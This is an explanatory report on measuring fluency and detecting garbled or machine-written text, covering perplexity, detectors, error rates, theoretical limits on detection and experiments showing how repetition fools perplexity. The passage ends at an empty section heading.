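# Detecting garbled and machine-generated text, and the limits of automatic fluency scores

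## Fluent, garbled and machine-written text, and how each is scored

Most of the text that language models produce is readable, but some of it loops, breaks off into stray symbols or turns into nonsense. People who evaluate these models need to catch such failures, often across thousands of outputs that nobody will read one by one. Teachers, editors and website operators instead want to know whether a person or a machine wrote a text that reads well. Both groups use largely the same tools: a statistic called perplexity, trained classifiers (including language models prompted to act as judges) and human ratings.

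Three separate questions are easy to confuse because the tools for answering them overlap: whether a text is fluent, meaning grammatical, natural and easy to read; whether it is damaged, so that part or all of it no longer reads as intended language; and whether a machine wrote it. Almost any combination of answers is possible. A bad scan can garble a letter that a person wrote carefully, and a model can produce a flawless paragraph or a page of nonsense. Text can also lack fluency without being damaged. A learner's sentence with the wrong verb endings isn't fluent, but it still reads as intended language and the reader understands it.

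Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (LLM means large language model), point out that human and machine text differ in how they were produced, but anyone checking has only the finished words. They also argue that researchers have no consistent definition of what detectors are supposed to detect. One definition they quote covers text that a machine merely modified or extended, which would include a person's essay that a machine had polished. Another requires the text to be cohesive, grammatical and pertinent, so fluency becomes part of the definition and, if taken literally, it excludes nonsense produced by a model.

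### Four kinds of bad output

Degenerate repetition is a loop: "The museum opens at nine. The museum opens at nine. The museum opens at nine." Each sentence is good English, and the fault appears only when they are read together. A single word can also repeat. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chatbot that begins a sound definition of natural language processing and ends it with "science science science".

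Stray tokens are fragments that don't belong in otherwise good prose, as in "The bridge opened in 1931 and still carries }}; two lanes of traffic słoń over the river." Most readers ignore the fragments and recover the intended sentence.

They can't do that with word salad, which consists of real words in a meaningless order, such as "Lantern the seven quickly because harbour of argues."

A fluent sentence can be entirely false, as in "The Danube rises in northern Portugal and empties into the Baltic, where Roman engineers dammed it in 1840." Fluency, as this report uses the term, doesn't include truth or relevance, so this sentence counts as fluent and not garbled. An evaluator would still call it bad output, and no measure of fluency alone will detect it.

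### Perplexity

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that, after "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller probabilities to other continuations. To generate text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and repeats. The model actually predicts tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Most common English words are single tokens, while the German word "Trägheit" takes three in one of the textbook's examples.

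The same probabilities can score a text that already exists. The evaluator runs a fixed language model, the scorer, over the text and records the probability it gives to each token that actually occurs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{-(\ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \cdots + \ln p_N)/N}$$

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The score averages over tokens because the raw probability of a text shrinks with every token added, which would make long texts look worse than short ones.

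If a scorer gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 1.61. These average about 1.50, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity, about 4.5. Multiplying the four probabilities (0.0025), inverting the product (400) and taking the fourth root gives the same answer. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a perplexity of k reflects as much uncertainty as a choice among k equally likely options. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a text in which the scorer gave every token a probability of 1.

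Now suppose a stray token appears in the second position, and the scorer gives it a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.25. If the other three probabilities stay the same (in practice the later ones would usually shift too), perplexity rises about sevenfold, from about 4.5 to about 31.6. In a hundred-token text whose other tokens average the same as the original four, the same stray token raises perplexity only from about 4.5 to 4.8, although a reader would notice it just as quickly.

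Perplexity depends on both the text and the scorer, so a reported perplexity of 20 means little unless the scorer is known. The chapter *N-gram Language Models* in the same textbook illustrates this with a toy language of three words, "red", "blue" and "green", and the text "red red red red blue". A scorer that gives each colour a probability of one third yields a perplexity of exactly 3, while one that gives "red" 0.8 and the others 0.1 each yields 1.89. The chapter adds that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if the models have identical vocabularies.

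Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026), in *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, a survey of ways to measure whether a transmitted message kept its meaning, call perplexity a weak proxy for fluency. They imagine a sender transmitting "The weather is cold today" and assign made-up but reasonable perplexity scores to three versions that might arrive: 18 for "It is freezing today", 22 for "A dog is sleeping on the sofa", and 120 for "Weather sofa tomorrow cold dog is". The garbled version scores far higher than the other two, but the sentence about the dog, which has lost the message completely, scores close to the good paraphrase.

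Generative perplexity is the perplexity of one model's output as measured by a separate model. It can mislead because a generator can lower it by producing predictable, repetitive text.

### Classifiers, judges and human raters

Unlike perplexity, which needs only a scorer, a trained classifier needs labelled examples. Its builders collect texts of two kinds, say human-written and machine-written, and adjust the program until its output separates them. The classifier takes a text and typically outputs a number between 0 and 1. A classifier that sorts texts by authorship is called a detector. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) build several kinds. The simplest use only 22 measurements of the text, including average sentence length, comma density and how often pairs of words recur. Others are existing language models, already trained on a great deal of text, that are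 trained further to predict the two labels.

A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the human text from the machine text in its training data, including differences its designers didn't intend it to use. Machine answers tend to be longer than human ones, so a classifier could do well just by measuring length. To prevent this, Baidya and colleagues paired each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count.

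A classifier's training labels determine which of the three questions it addresses. If the labels are quality ratings, it estimates quality. Some quality estimators also read the source message, so they may mark down the sleeping dog example. A program can also check only for damage. *Building the Junk Detector*, part of the documentation for Apache Tika, an open-source tool that extracts text from files, describes a table for each writing system of how likely one byte is to follow another in clean text. Text with improbable byte pairs is probably corrupt, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it.

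A model judge is a general-purpose language model that, without special training, assesses a text by following a plain-language instruction. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of detectors on social media posts about disasters, instructs its judge to decide whether a post is primarily human-written or AI-generated. The score is the probability the model assigns to the answer "AI", divided by the sum of its probabilities for "AI" and "HUMAN". If "AI" has a probability of 0.06 and "HUMAN" 0.02, the score is 0.75. The remaining 0.92, which belongs to neither answer, is left out of the calculation. Separately, the benchmark's program has the model write a few tokens and records whether they contain exactly one of the two labels.

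Human raters can answer any of the three questions, so the wording of the question matters a good deal. A rater asked only about fluency might fairly give full marks to the false sentence about the Danube. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) lists criteria that researchers give to people judging machine-made puns, and it separates several that people often confuse in everyday speech. Fluency there means that a sentence is grammatical and flows naturally, and readability means that its meaning is easy to grasp. Coherence means that the text is logically consistent and the senses of its words suit the context or, for longer texts, that the sentences fit together as a whole. Raters either give each text a mark or choose the better of two.

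### Thresholds and errors

Most of these tools output a number, but their users usually want a yes or a no, so the tool flags every text on one side of a threshold. The following invented results are for a detector run on 300 texts of known authorship.

| | Flagged as machine-written | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine-written | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human-written | 10 | 190 | 200 |

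The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, here 10 out of 200, or 5%. The false-negative rate is the share of machine-written texts that it misses, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Moving the threshold generally lowers one rate and raises the other. A stricter setting might flag only 2 of the human texts but also only 50 of the machine ones, for rates of 1% and 50%. Users often fix the false-positive rate and accept the false-negative rate that results. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) describes this practice for one open detector, where the threshold is based on the false-positive rate the user is willing to tolerate.

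A false-positive rate of 5% means that the detector flags 5% of human texts, not that 5% of its flags are wrong. In the table, 10 of the 90 flags are wrong, about 11%. If there were 2,000 human texts and both error rates stayed the same, the detector would flag 100 of them along with the same 80 machine texts, and more than half of its flags would be wrong. The proportion of wrong flags rises because the base rate, the share of machine-written texts in the pool, is lower.

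Researchers who want to compare detectors without choosing a threshold often report AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. If two machine texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three human texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the machine text scores higher in five of the six pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the score does sort the texts, but in the opposite direction from the one assumed. The same measure applies to damage detection, with "garbled" and "clean" in place of "machine" and "human".

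### Two opposite readings of low perplexity

People interpret perplexity in different ways. Those who score fluency conventionally treat lower perplexity as a sign of better text, according to Wang and colleagues, who criticise the convention. *LegalWiz* (2025) applies it in a system that writes legal documents containing deliberate contradictions. The system rejects any document whose perplexity exceeds 22 under GPT-2, an older language model often used for scoring.

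People who detect machine text take low perplexity as a sign of it, with some justification. A model writes by choosing tokens it rates as probable, and another model trained on similar material will tend to rate them similarly. People more often choose words that neither model would have predicted. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* accordingly links high perplexity with human stylistic creativity. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), which is about rewriting machine prose in a human style, warns that "lower is not always better" and treats perplexity far below that of human writing as a sign of over-smooth text.

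If a quality filter and a detector used the same scorer and the same perplexity threshold of 22, the detector would flag every document the filter keeps as suspected machine text and accept as human every document the filter discards. Real detectors set their thresholds elsewhere, and many use more than raw perplexity, but they still treat low perplexity as a sign of machine text, while quality filters treat it as a sign of good text.

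A detector that relies on perplexity alone is most likely to mistake human writing for machine text when the writing is plain. Safety notices, form letters and textbook definitions use expected words in the expected order so that they are easy to follow, and the detector may well flag them as a result. The same detector classifies garbled machine output as human, because word salad has very high perplexity and the detector flags only text with low perplexity.

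Fluent machine text can also escape detection. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) gives the example of a chatbot asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The reply is fluent but has high perplexity because the request is so odd. The paper's detector therefore compares a text's perplexity with the perplexity expected of a machine writing the same passage.

Perplexity is an unreliable measure of fluency when text loops. Once a sentence has repeated a few times, the next repetition is easy to predict, so perplexity falls and the text appears to improve. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) tries to correct for this by also measuring variety. Its score is the square of the share of word pairs that are distinct, divided by the logarithm of the perplexity. In an invented example, a loop has a perplexity of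 2 and ordinary prose has a perplexity of 20, so perplexity alone would favor the loop. If a tenth of the loop's word pairs are distinct and nine tenths of the prose's are, the loop scores about 0.01 and the prose about 0.27.

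## What can be proved about perplexity and about detection

Measuring variety within a text helps catch loops but not repetition across texts. Evaluators often grade a generator by its average perplexity over hundreds of outputs, and a short calculation shows that a program that prints one text over and over gets the best possible grade. Separate proofs show that there is a limit to how well any detector can perform, however well it is designed. The proofs are simple, and most of the disagreement is about whether their assumptions fit real models and writers.

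### Perplexity on human text and on a model's own text

In the older use of perplexity, an evaluator sets aside human text that a model never saw in training and computes the perplexity that the model gives it. The model under test acts as the scorer. Part of the resulting number comes from the human text, which would be somewhat unpredictable even to a perfect model, and the rest comes from the gap between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, write the logarithm of this perplexity as a sum of those two parts:

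$$\ln(\text{perplexity on human text}) = \frac{H(P) + D(P\,\|\,M)}{L}$$

P is the probability distribution of human texts, M is the model's distribution, and L is the number of tokens in each text. H is entropy, the average negative log-probability of a source's texts under its own distribution, which measures how varied the source is. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount by which this average rises when texts from P are scored with M's probabilities instead of P's. It is zero when M matches P and positive otherwise. H(P) is the same for all models tested on the same text with the same tokens, so a lower score can only mean that M is closer to P.

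Some generators can't be tested this way. A diffusion language model starts from a fully corrupted sequence, such as a row of blanks, and revises many positions at each step. It can reach the same text by an enormous number of routes, and computing the text's probability would mean adding up the probabilities of all of them. Researchers who build these models usually report generative perplexity instead, typically with GPT-2 Large from 2019 as the scorer.

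To see what it measures, take any text x and write G for the generator's distribution and R for the scorer's:

$$-\ln R(x) = -\ln G(x) + \ln\frac{G(x)}{R(x)}$$

This is true of every text that G can print, because the two G terms cancel. Averaging both sides over the texts that the generator prints turns the first term on the right into the generator's entropy and the second into its divergence from the scorer:

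$$\ln(\text{generative perplexity}) = \frac{H(G) + D(G\,\|\,R)}{L}$$

The entropy term is no longer the same for all models. A developer can lower the score by bringing the model's distribution of texts closer to the scorer's, or just by making the texts less varied, and no one can tell from the score alone which happened.

Suppose only three texts exist, each one token long, and the scorer gives text A a probability of 0.5 and texts B and C 0.25 each. Three generators would score as follows.

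| Generator | Chance of A, B, C | Entropy | Divergence | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copies the scorer exactly | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.04 | 0 | 2.83 |
| Never prints C | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 2.52 |
| Prints only A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.00 |

The perfect copy ranks last. Dropping C raises a generator's divergence by 0.29 but lowers its entropy by 0.40, so its score improves. On held-out human text that contained C, the same generator would have infinite perplexity, because it gives C a probability of zero.

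The argument works for any number of texts. A generator's log-perplexity is the average of −ln R(x), per token, over the texts it prints. An average can't be lower than its smallest value, which here belongs to the scorer's most likely text. A generator reaches this minimum only by printing that text every time, or any of the most likely texts if several tie. A perfect copy of the scorer also prints less likely texts, so its average is higher.

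Perplexity also never rises as a generator moves toward collapse. Franca and Tong consider a generator that outputs the scorer's most probable text some of the time and otherwise samples from the scorer. Its log-perplexity falls linearly as the share of the most probable text rises. In the example above, a generator that does each half the time has a perplexity of about 2.38, between 2.83 for sampling alone and 2.00 for the most probable text alone.

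### How far a small loss of variety moves the score

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If the divergence stays fixed and entropy falls by δ nats per token, generative perplexity shrinks by a factor of e^δ. When δ is 0.3, perplexity falls to about 74% of its old value, so a score of 40 becomes about 30. That would look like clear progress in a table of results, even though the generator is no closer to the scorer than before.

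*Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) uses this factor to explain a practical problem with comparing diffusion models. Most language models have a temperature setting, which users can adjust to sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the program draws a token. A lower temperature makes likely tokens even likelier and so reduces entropy. When Pynadath and colleagues compared three models (MDLM, Duo and CANDI) at three combinations of temperatures, with nothing else altered, the ranking by generative perplexity changed completely from one combination to the next.

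They describe the competing models' entropies as within about 0.3 of each other, but in their own figures the gap between the highest and lowest is 0.2 to 0.4 for two of the combinations and 0.4 to 0.8 for the other. A gap of 0.8 could change perplexity by a factor of more than two. These are also unigram entropies, which only substitute for the entropy in the formula, and the main dispute is whether they are a good substitute.

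### Scores for one text at a time

The proof that a collapsed generator gets the best score uses only the fact that a generator's perplexity score is an average of scores for separate texts. Franca and Tong point out that the proof therefore covers every score with that property. For example, if a model judge marks texts out of ten and one generator's varied outputs average 7, with a best mark of 9, then a generator that prints only that best text averages 9.

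The result would be the same even if the judge were an infallible critic or a panel of people, because a judge who reads texts one at a time can't tell that they are all identical. Asking the judge to choose the better of two texts doesn't help if the opposing texts come from a fixed pool, because the generator does best by repeating whichever text in its range wins most often against that pool.

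The text that gets repeated does depend on the judge. The text a good judge rates highest is presumably good, whereas the text the scorer rates most likely only has to be predictable. Both methods replace the human reader with a model, but perplexity also replaces quality with predictability. Franca and Tong therefore prefer model judges to generative perplexity, though they still want a measure of variety reported alongside the judge's ratings.

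This matters to people who compare generators, because a model that answers every prompt with the same excellent paragraph is not a good model. It matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a single output is readable.

### Unigram entropy as a safeguard

Researchers usually report unigram entropy alongside generative perplexity to guard against repetitive text. An evaluator counts how often each token occurs in a text, converts the counts to shares, computes the entropy of those shares, and averages the result over the generator's outputs. If tokens are words, "the dog and the cat slept" has one word with a share of 2/6 and four with 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 1.56 nats. Six different words would give 1.79, and one word repeated six times would give 0. Word order does not affect the entropy.

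Pynadath and colleagues measured unigram entropy on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that researchers commonly use to train and test small models. The average was 5.43, and most texts fell between 5.2 and 5.7. A text that keeps repeating a few words falls far below that range, so unigram entropy does detect this kind of repetition, as researchers intended.

Pynadath and colleagues use unigram entropy as a proxy for the entropy term in the formula, H(G)/L, to compare models. They run each model at many temperatures and plot unigram entropy against generative perplexity, which gives a curve for each model. They then compare the curves at equal entropy or at equal perplexity. If two models have the same perplexity, the formula implies that the one with higher entropy has the smaller divergence from the scorer.

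This improves on single scores because lowering a model's temperature is no longer enough to make it rank first, but it doesn't always show which model is best. When Pynadath and colleagues matched the models to the typical entropy of human text, Duo did best, but CANDI did best at a matched perplexity of about 17, which is also close to that of human text. The curves also hardly moved between 50,000 and 1,000,000 training steps. That could mean that small models stop improving early, but Pynadath and colleagues acknowledge that generative perplexity may be too coarse to detect the improvement.

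The method assumes that unigram entropy ranks generators in the same order as true entropy. Pynadath and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and defend it by arguing that unigram entropy approximates the average unpredictability of the token at each position, which is an upper limit on true entropy per token. A low unigram entropy would then mean that true entropy is also low, while a high one would allow true entropy to be high.

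A generator with room for variety may still not produce it, and Franca and Tong show that the approximation itself fails when a generator repeats itself from one output to the next. They distinguish unigram entropy, which measures variety within each text, from position-wise entropy, which measures variety across texts. To compute position-wise entropy, an evaluator measures how varied the first tokens of all the outputs are, does the same for each later position, and averages the results. Generators that write only three-word texts made of "red", "green" and "blue" illustrate the difference.

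| Generator | Unigram entropy | Position-wise entropy | True entropy per token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always prints "red green blue" | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks one colour at random and prints it three times | 0 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Picks each word at random | 0.67 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Unigram entropy ranks the generator with no variety first. It also gives 0 to the generator that repeats a random colour, whose true entropy is above 0, so it isn't a reliable upper limit on true entropy.

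Position-wise entropy is a true upper limit, and it drops to zero when every output is identical, so Franca and Tong recommend reporting it. But it can't fully correct the score, because it can miss differences in variety. The last two generators in the table have the same position-wise entropy, even though one is three times as varied as the other. If an evaluator divides perplexity by the exponential of position-wise entropy, a generator can improve its adjusted score by copying the first half of each text into the second half.

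Nobody can measure the generator's true entropy from a practical number of samples, so subtracting it is not a workable remedy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 1,024 tokens, the number of possible texts has more than 4,800 digits. A typical test collects about a thousand outputs, and nearly all of them are different. The simplest estimate of entropy is then close to the logarithm of the number of samples, whether the generator could have written a few thousand different texts or billions. Even with a perfect measurement, the subtraction would give only the divergence of the generator from the scorer, which penalizes a generator only slightly for never writing whole categories of human text.

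### Three texts are enough to fake both scores

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result in *Open CDLM*, a benchmark for diffusion models that work with continuous values. For any generator whose texts all have the same length, there is another that produces at most three of those texts and has exactly the same generative perplexity and average unigram entropy.

This is because each text has two numbers, its average negative log-probability per token and its unigram entropy, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane. A generator's two scores come from the weighted average of its points. That average lies inside the outline of the points, so it also lies within, or on the edge of, a triangle formed by three of them. Suitable weights on those three texts reproduce the average.

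For example, suppose a generator averages 3.0 in negative log-probability (a perplexity of about 20) and 5.4 in unigram entropy. A substitute that prints only three texts, scoring (2.0, 5.2), (3.5, 5.7) and (4.0, 5.2), with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, has the same averages. Its entropy can't exceed ln 3, about 1.1 nats for an entire text. Collecting more outputs doesn't help these scores tell the two generators apart, because it only measures the same two averages more precisely. The condition on length matters because perplexity pools all the tokens, so longer texts would count for more in the average.

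Jiang and colleagues also show the effect with real prose. They took 512 passages from OpenWebText, which had a generative perplexity of 15.14 and a unigram entropy of 5.44, and replaced them with 512 copies of one carefully chosen passage. Perplexity fell to 6.43 and entropy rose to 5.74, so both scores improved. In a test with shorter texts, they replaced 512 different passages with 64 passages repeated eight times each. Perplexity went from 25.96 to 25.69 and entropy changed by no more than 0.01, differences no evaluator would notice. MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones and comes close to 1 when they match, fell from 0.96 to 0.06. Counting exact duplicates is easier to fool than MAUVE, because adding a different number to the end of each copy brings the count to zero.

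The theorem shows that a generator can collapse and still score well on both measures, not that this is common. Nobody builds a three-text generator, and models trained in the ordinary way may rarely collapse so severely, which gives some support to the use of temperature curves. However, Franca and Tong found a milder version of the problem in a trained diffusion model called CoBit-M. It had the lowest generative perplexity of the trained models they tested on OpenWebText, 19.3, and its unigram entropy of 5.39 was within the range that Pynadath and colleagues consider most typical of human text. Yet its outputs shared far more wording with one another than human texts did, scoring 0.55 against 0.05 on a scale where 1 means identical. Franca and Tong also built generators that score well on both measures while producing nonsense.

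### The overlap between human and machine writing

Measures such as MAUVE are designed to estimate how far a generator's distribution is from that of human text. That distance also limits how well anyone can tell the two kinds of text apart.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines two lotteries over all possible essays, one for human writers and one for a machine. A detector is given an essay and must decide which lottery it was drawn from. Even with every advantage, including the exact odds for both lotteries, its best rule is to choose the lottery more likely to produce that essay, and this rule is wrong whenever the essay came from the less likely one.

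The relevant distance is total variation, TV for short. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same set of texts. Adding up the absolute differences for individual texts and halving the total gives the same number. It is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when they have no text in common. If human and machine essays are equally common, Schnell shows that the lowest error rate any detector can achieve is

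$$\text{lowest possible error} = \frac{1 - TV}{2}$$

Suppose again that there are only three texts. People write them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the machine writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, and TV is half their sum, 0.2. The best detector attributes the first text to a person and the third to the machine, and guesses at the second. It is wrong 40% of the time.

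Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this distance into a limit on AUROC. At any threshold, the texts that a detector flags form a set. The machine's probability for that set is the detection rate, and the human probability for it is the false-positive rate. By the definition of TV, these can't differ by more than TV:

$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false-positive rate} + TV$$

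The detection rate also can't exceed 1. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold moves, so the area under this ceiling is the most it can be. The ceiling rises from TV to 1 while the false-positive rate goes from 0 to 1 − TV, and it is flat from there on. Adding the sloping part to the flat part gives

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{(1+TV)(1-TV)}{2} + TV = \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

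With TV at 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate can't exceed 21%. A teacher willing to accuse one honest student in a hundred would miss at least 79% of the machine-written essays. Detecting 90% of them at the same false-positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

Even the best possible detector can fall short of these limits. In the three-text example, its AUROC is only 0.63, and at a false-positive rate of 1% it catches under 2% of machine texts, where the limit is 21%. A detector can reach the AUROC limit only if the difference between the sources consists entirely of texts that one source writes and the other never does. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives the same inequality but wrongly states that the best possible detector always reaches the AUROC limit.

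Perfect detection requires a total variation distance of exactly 1. Schnell adds that we could be certain that a machine wrote a particular essay only if no person could have written it, which is hard to maintain about ordinary prose. If a machine is far more likely than a person to produce an essay, that is strong evidence, but not proof, that a machine wrote it.

### Longer texts and more samples

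The limit applies to all the text a detector is given, and Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this is often more than one short text. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. Small differences that mean little in one post add up over many.

In the three-text example, TV rises from 0.2 for one text to 0.28 for two independent texts from the same source, which raises the limit on AUROC from 0.68 to 0.74. For a hundred texts, TV is above 0.95. Chakraborty and colleagues show that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as independent samples accumulate, provided the two sources differ at all. They estimate that reaching a given AUROC takes on the order of 1/TV² samples, where TV is the distance for a single sample. Halving that distance roughly quadruples the number of samples needed, and at a distance of 0.01 the detector would need thousands.

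Sentences in one essay aren't independent, however. The second sentence usually continues the topic and style of the first, so it adds less evidence than a fresh sample would. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent text under a particular model of the dependence, and the required number of samples rises as the dependence gets stronger. Schnell argues only that a longer text can't make the best detector worse, since the detector could ignore the extra words. Its error may not shrink to zero, for example if a machine and a person differ only in how they open an essay.

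The experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues are weaker than their mathematics. They estimated the best possible detector's AUROC from word sequences in small collections of human and GPT-2 passages, and the estimate rose from 58% to 97% as the sequences grew from one word to six. Part of that rise is probably an artefact of the small sample. Nearly every six-word sequence occurs in it only once, so two batches of human text might also look very different. In another test, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. If the passages provided equal and independent evidence and the scores were normally distributed, the AUROC should have risen to only about 81%, so the pairing may have changed something besides the amount of text.

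Sadasivan and colleagues are right about a single short text from a machine that closely imitates people, and Chakraborty and colleagues are right about a large collection from one source. A teacher with one essay is closer to the first case. More essays from the same student help only if one source wrote them all, which is not true if the student used a chatbot just once.

### Nobody knows the true distance

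Both sides' formulas depend on TV, which nobody can compute for real text because there are too many possible texts to estimate their probabilities. The argument that detection will get harder therefore rests on the assumption that the output of more advanced models is closer to human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for this assumption. They trained small networks of increasing size on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and found that it fell as the networks grew. They also sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups, replaced every token with its group, and estimated the distance between the output of four sizes of GPT-2 and the kind of web text GPT-2 had learned from. This distance also fell as model size increased.

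Replacing 50,000 tokens with five labels hides most of what distinguishes one text from another, so the real distances could be much larger. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate text. Developers train chatbots further to give answers that people rate highly, which is a different goal, so a more capable chatbot doesn't necessarily imitate human writing more closely.

Schnell raises the more basic difficulty that human writing has no single distribution. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language are different sources. Machine text also varies with the model, the prompt, the settings and any later editing. A general-purpose detector has to distinguish every human source from every machine source, and it will do worst on the closest pair, which may be untested. Schnell's two lotteries also leave out essays that a person and a machine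 wrote together.

If a detector reaches an AUROC of 0.95 in a test, the inequality implies that TV is at least 0.68 for the two sources in that test, apart from sampling error. A low AUROC doesn't show that the distance is small, because the detector may be a bad one.

A developer can also increase the distance with a watermark. For example, the developer can make the model favour tokens from a secret list that changes with the preceding words, so that its text contains more of them than a person's would. The limit on AUROC can then be close to 1, but rewriting the text can lower it again. In one test by Sadasivan and colleagues, repeated machine paraphrasing cut the detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

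## Experiments that score deliberately bad text with perplexity

Evaluators rarely see a generator that prints one text forever, although it is a convenient case for a proof. They more often see loops, missing punctuation and sentences that drift into nonsense. Several groups of researchers have deliberately produced such text, or damaged good text, to see how perplexity changes.

### Why the most probable text is bad

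Early evidence came from attempts to improve GPT-2's writing by changing how tokens are picked from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps those with the highest total probability. Pure sampling draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. If a good model gave its highest probabilities to its best writing, beam search should do well.

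Perplexity did badly when Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages and collected 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens for each decoding method. They computed perplexity with the same model and counted the texts that ended in a loop, meaning a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Source of text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop |
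|---|---:|---:|
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

One prompt was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, while pure sampling produced text about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Pure sampling goes wrong because tens of thousands of tokens are each improbable but together come up fairly often, and every odd token becomes context for the next one. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy. It draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, 95% in the table.

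Holtzman and colleagues found that each time they repeated a phrase, the model gave it a higher probability. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even ones sampled at random instead of taken from human writing.

Human text rarely goes on for long without a word to which the model assigns low probability. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a property of language itself, since people tend not to say what their listener could have guessed. They therefore argue that a generator should aim for a perplexity close to that of human text. A score far below the human one then suggests loops, while a score far above it suggests noise.

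### Damaging good text

Wang and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages of 3 to 481 tokens from well-rated Wikipedia articles. The scores varied with length, though they should have been about the same if perplexity measured quality. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and scores stabilized only above about 100 tokens. Splitting a passage in two also made it score worse. Two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 together, presumably because the model has little context for the opening words of any text.

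They then repeated the ending of every passage, as a malfunctioning model might.

| Change to the ending | Mean perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 412 | – |
| Last token repeated once | 235 | 70% |
| Last token repeated 9 times | 36 | 0.5% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 36 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

The means are misleading, as the row for a single repeated token shows. Perplexity rose in 70% of the passages, as it should, but the mean fell because a few very short passages with enormous scores dominate it. Longer repeats lowered perplexity in almost every passage. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that making a passage longer lowers perplexity on its own. But the added length can't be the whole explanation, because ten extra tokens hardly change the length of a 200-token passage, yet repeating the last ten tokens lowered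 the score of nearly 98% of passages.

Removing only the final punctuation mark, a change few readers would mind, raised mean perplexity from 169 to 280 in a slightly different selection of passages. Part of the reason may be that a full stop is easy to predict, which lowers the average. Suppose a sentence has nine words with a perplexity of 200 and a full stop with a probability of 0.5. Removing the full stop raises the sentence's perplexity from about 126 to 200. With 99 such words, the rise is only from 191 to 200.

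A much newer scorer has the same weaknesses. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* used the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to score short texts that explain a program's decisions, such as why it rated a loan applicant a good risk. One six-sentence explanation had a perplexity of 118 after its first sentence and 15.1 by the end. Across six datasets, explanations from a fill-in template averaged between 3.7 and 5.1, while those a language model wrote averaged between 7 and 23. The template texts were dull and repetitive but readable.

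The same paper includes a paragraph written to explain nothing, with statements such as "the outcome is what it is". Its perplexity was 17.4, close to the real explanation's 15.1. Shuffling the sentences of the real explanation, however, raised its perplexity to 22.9.

### Four generators that need no training

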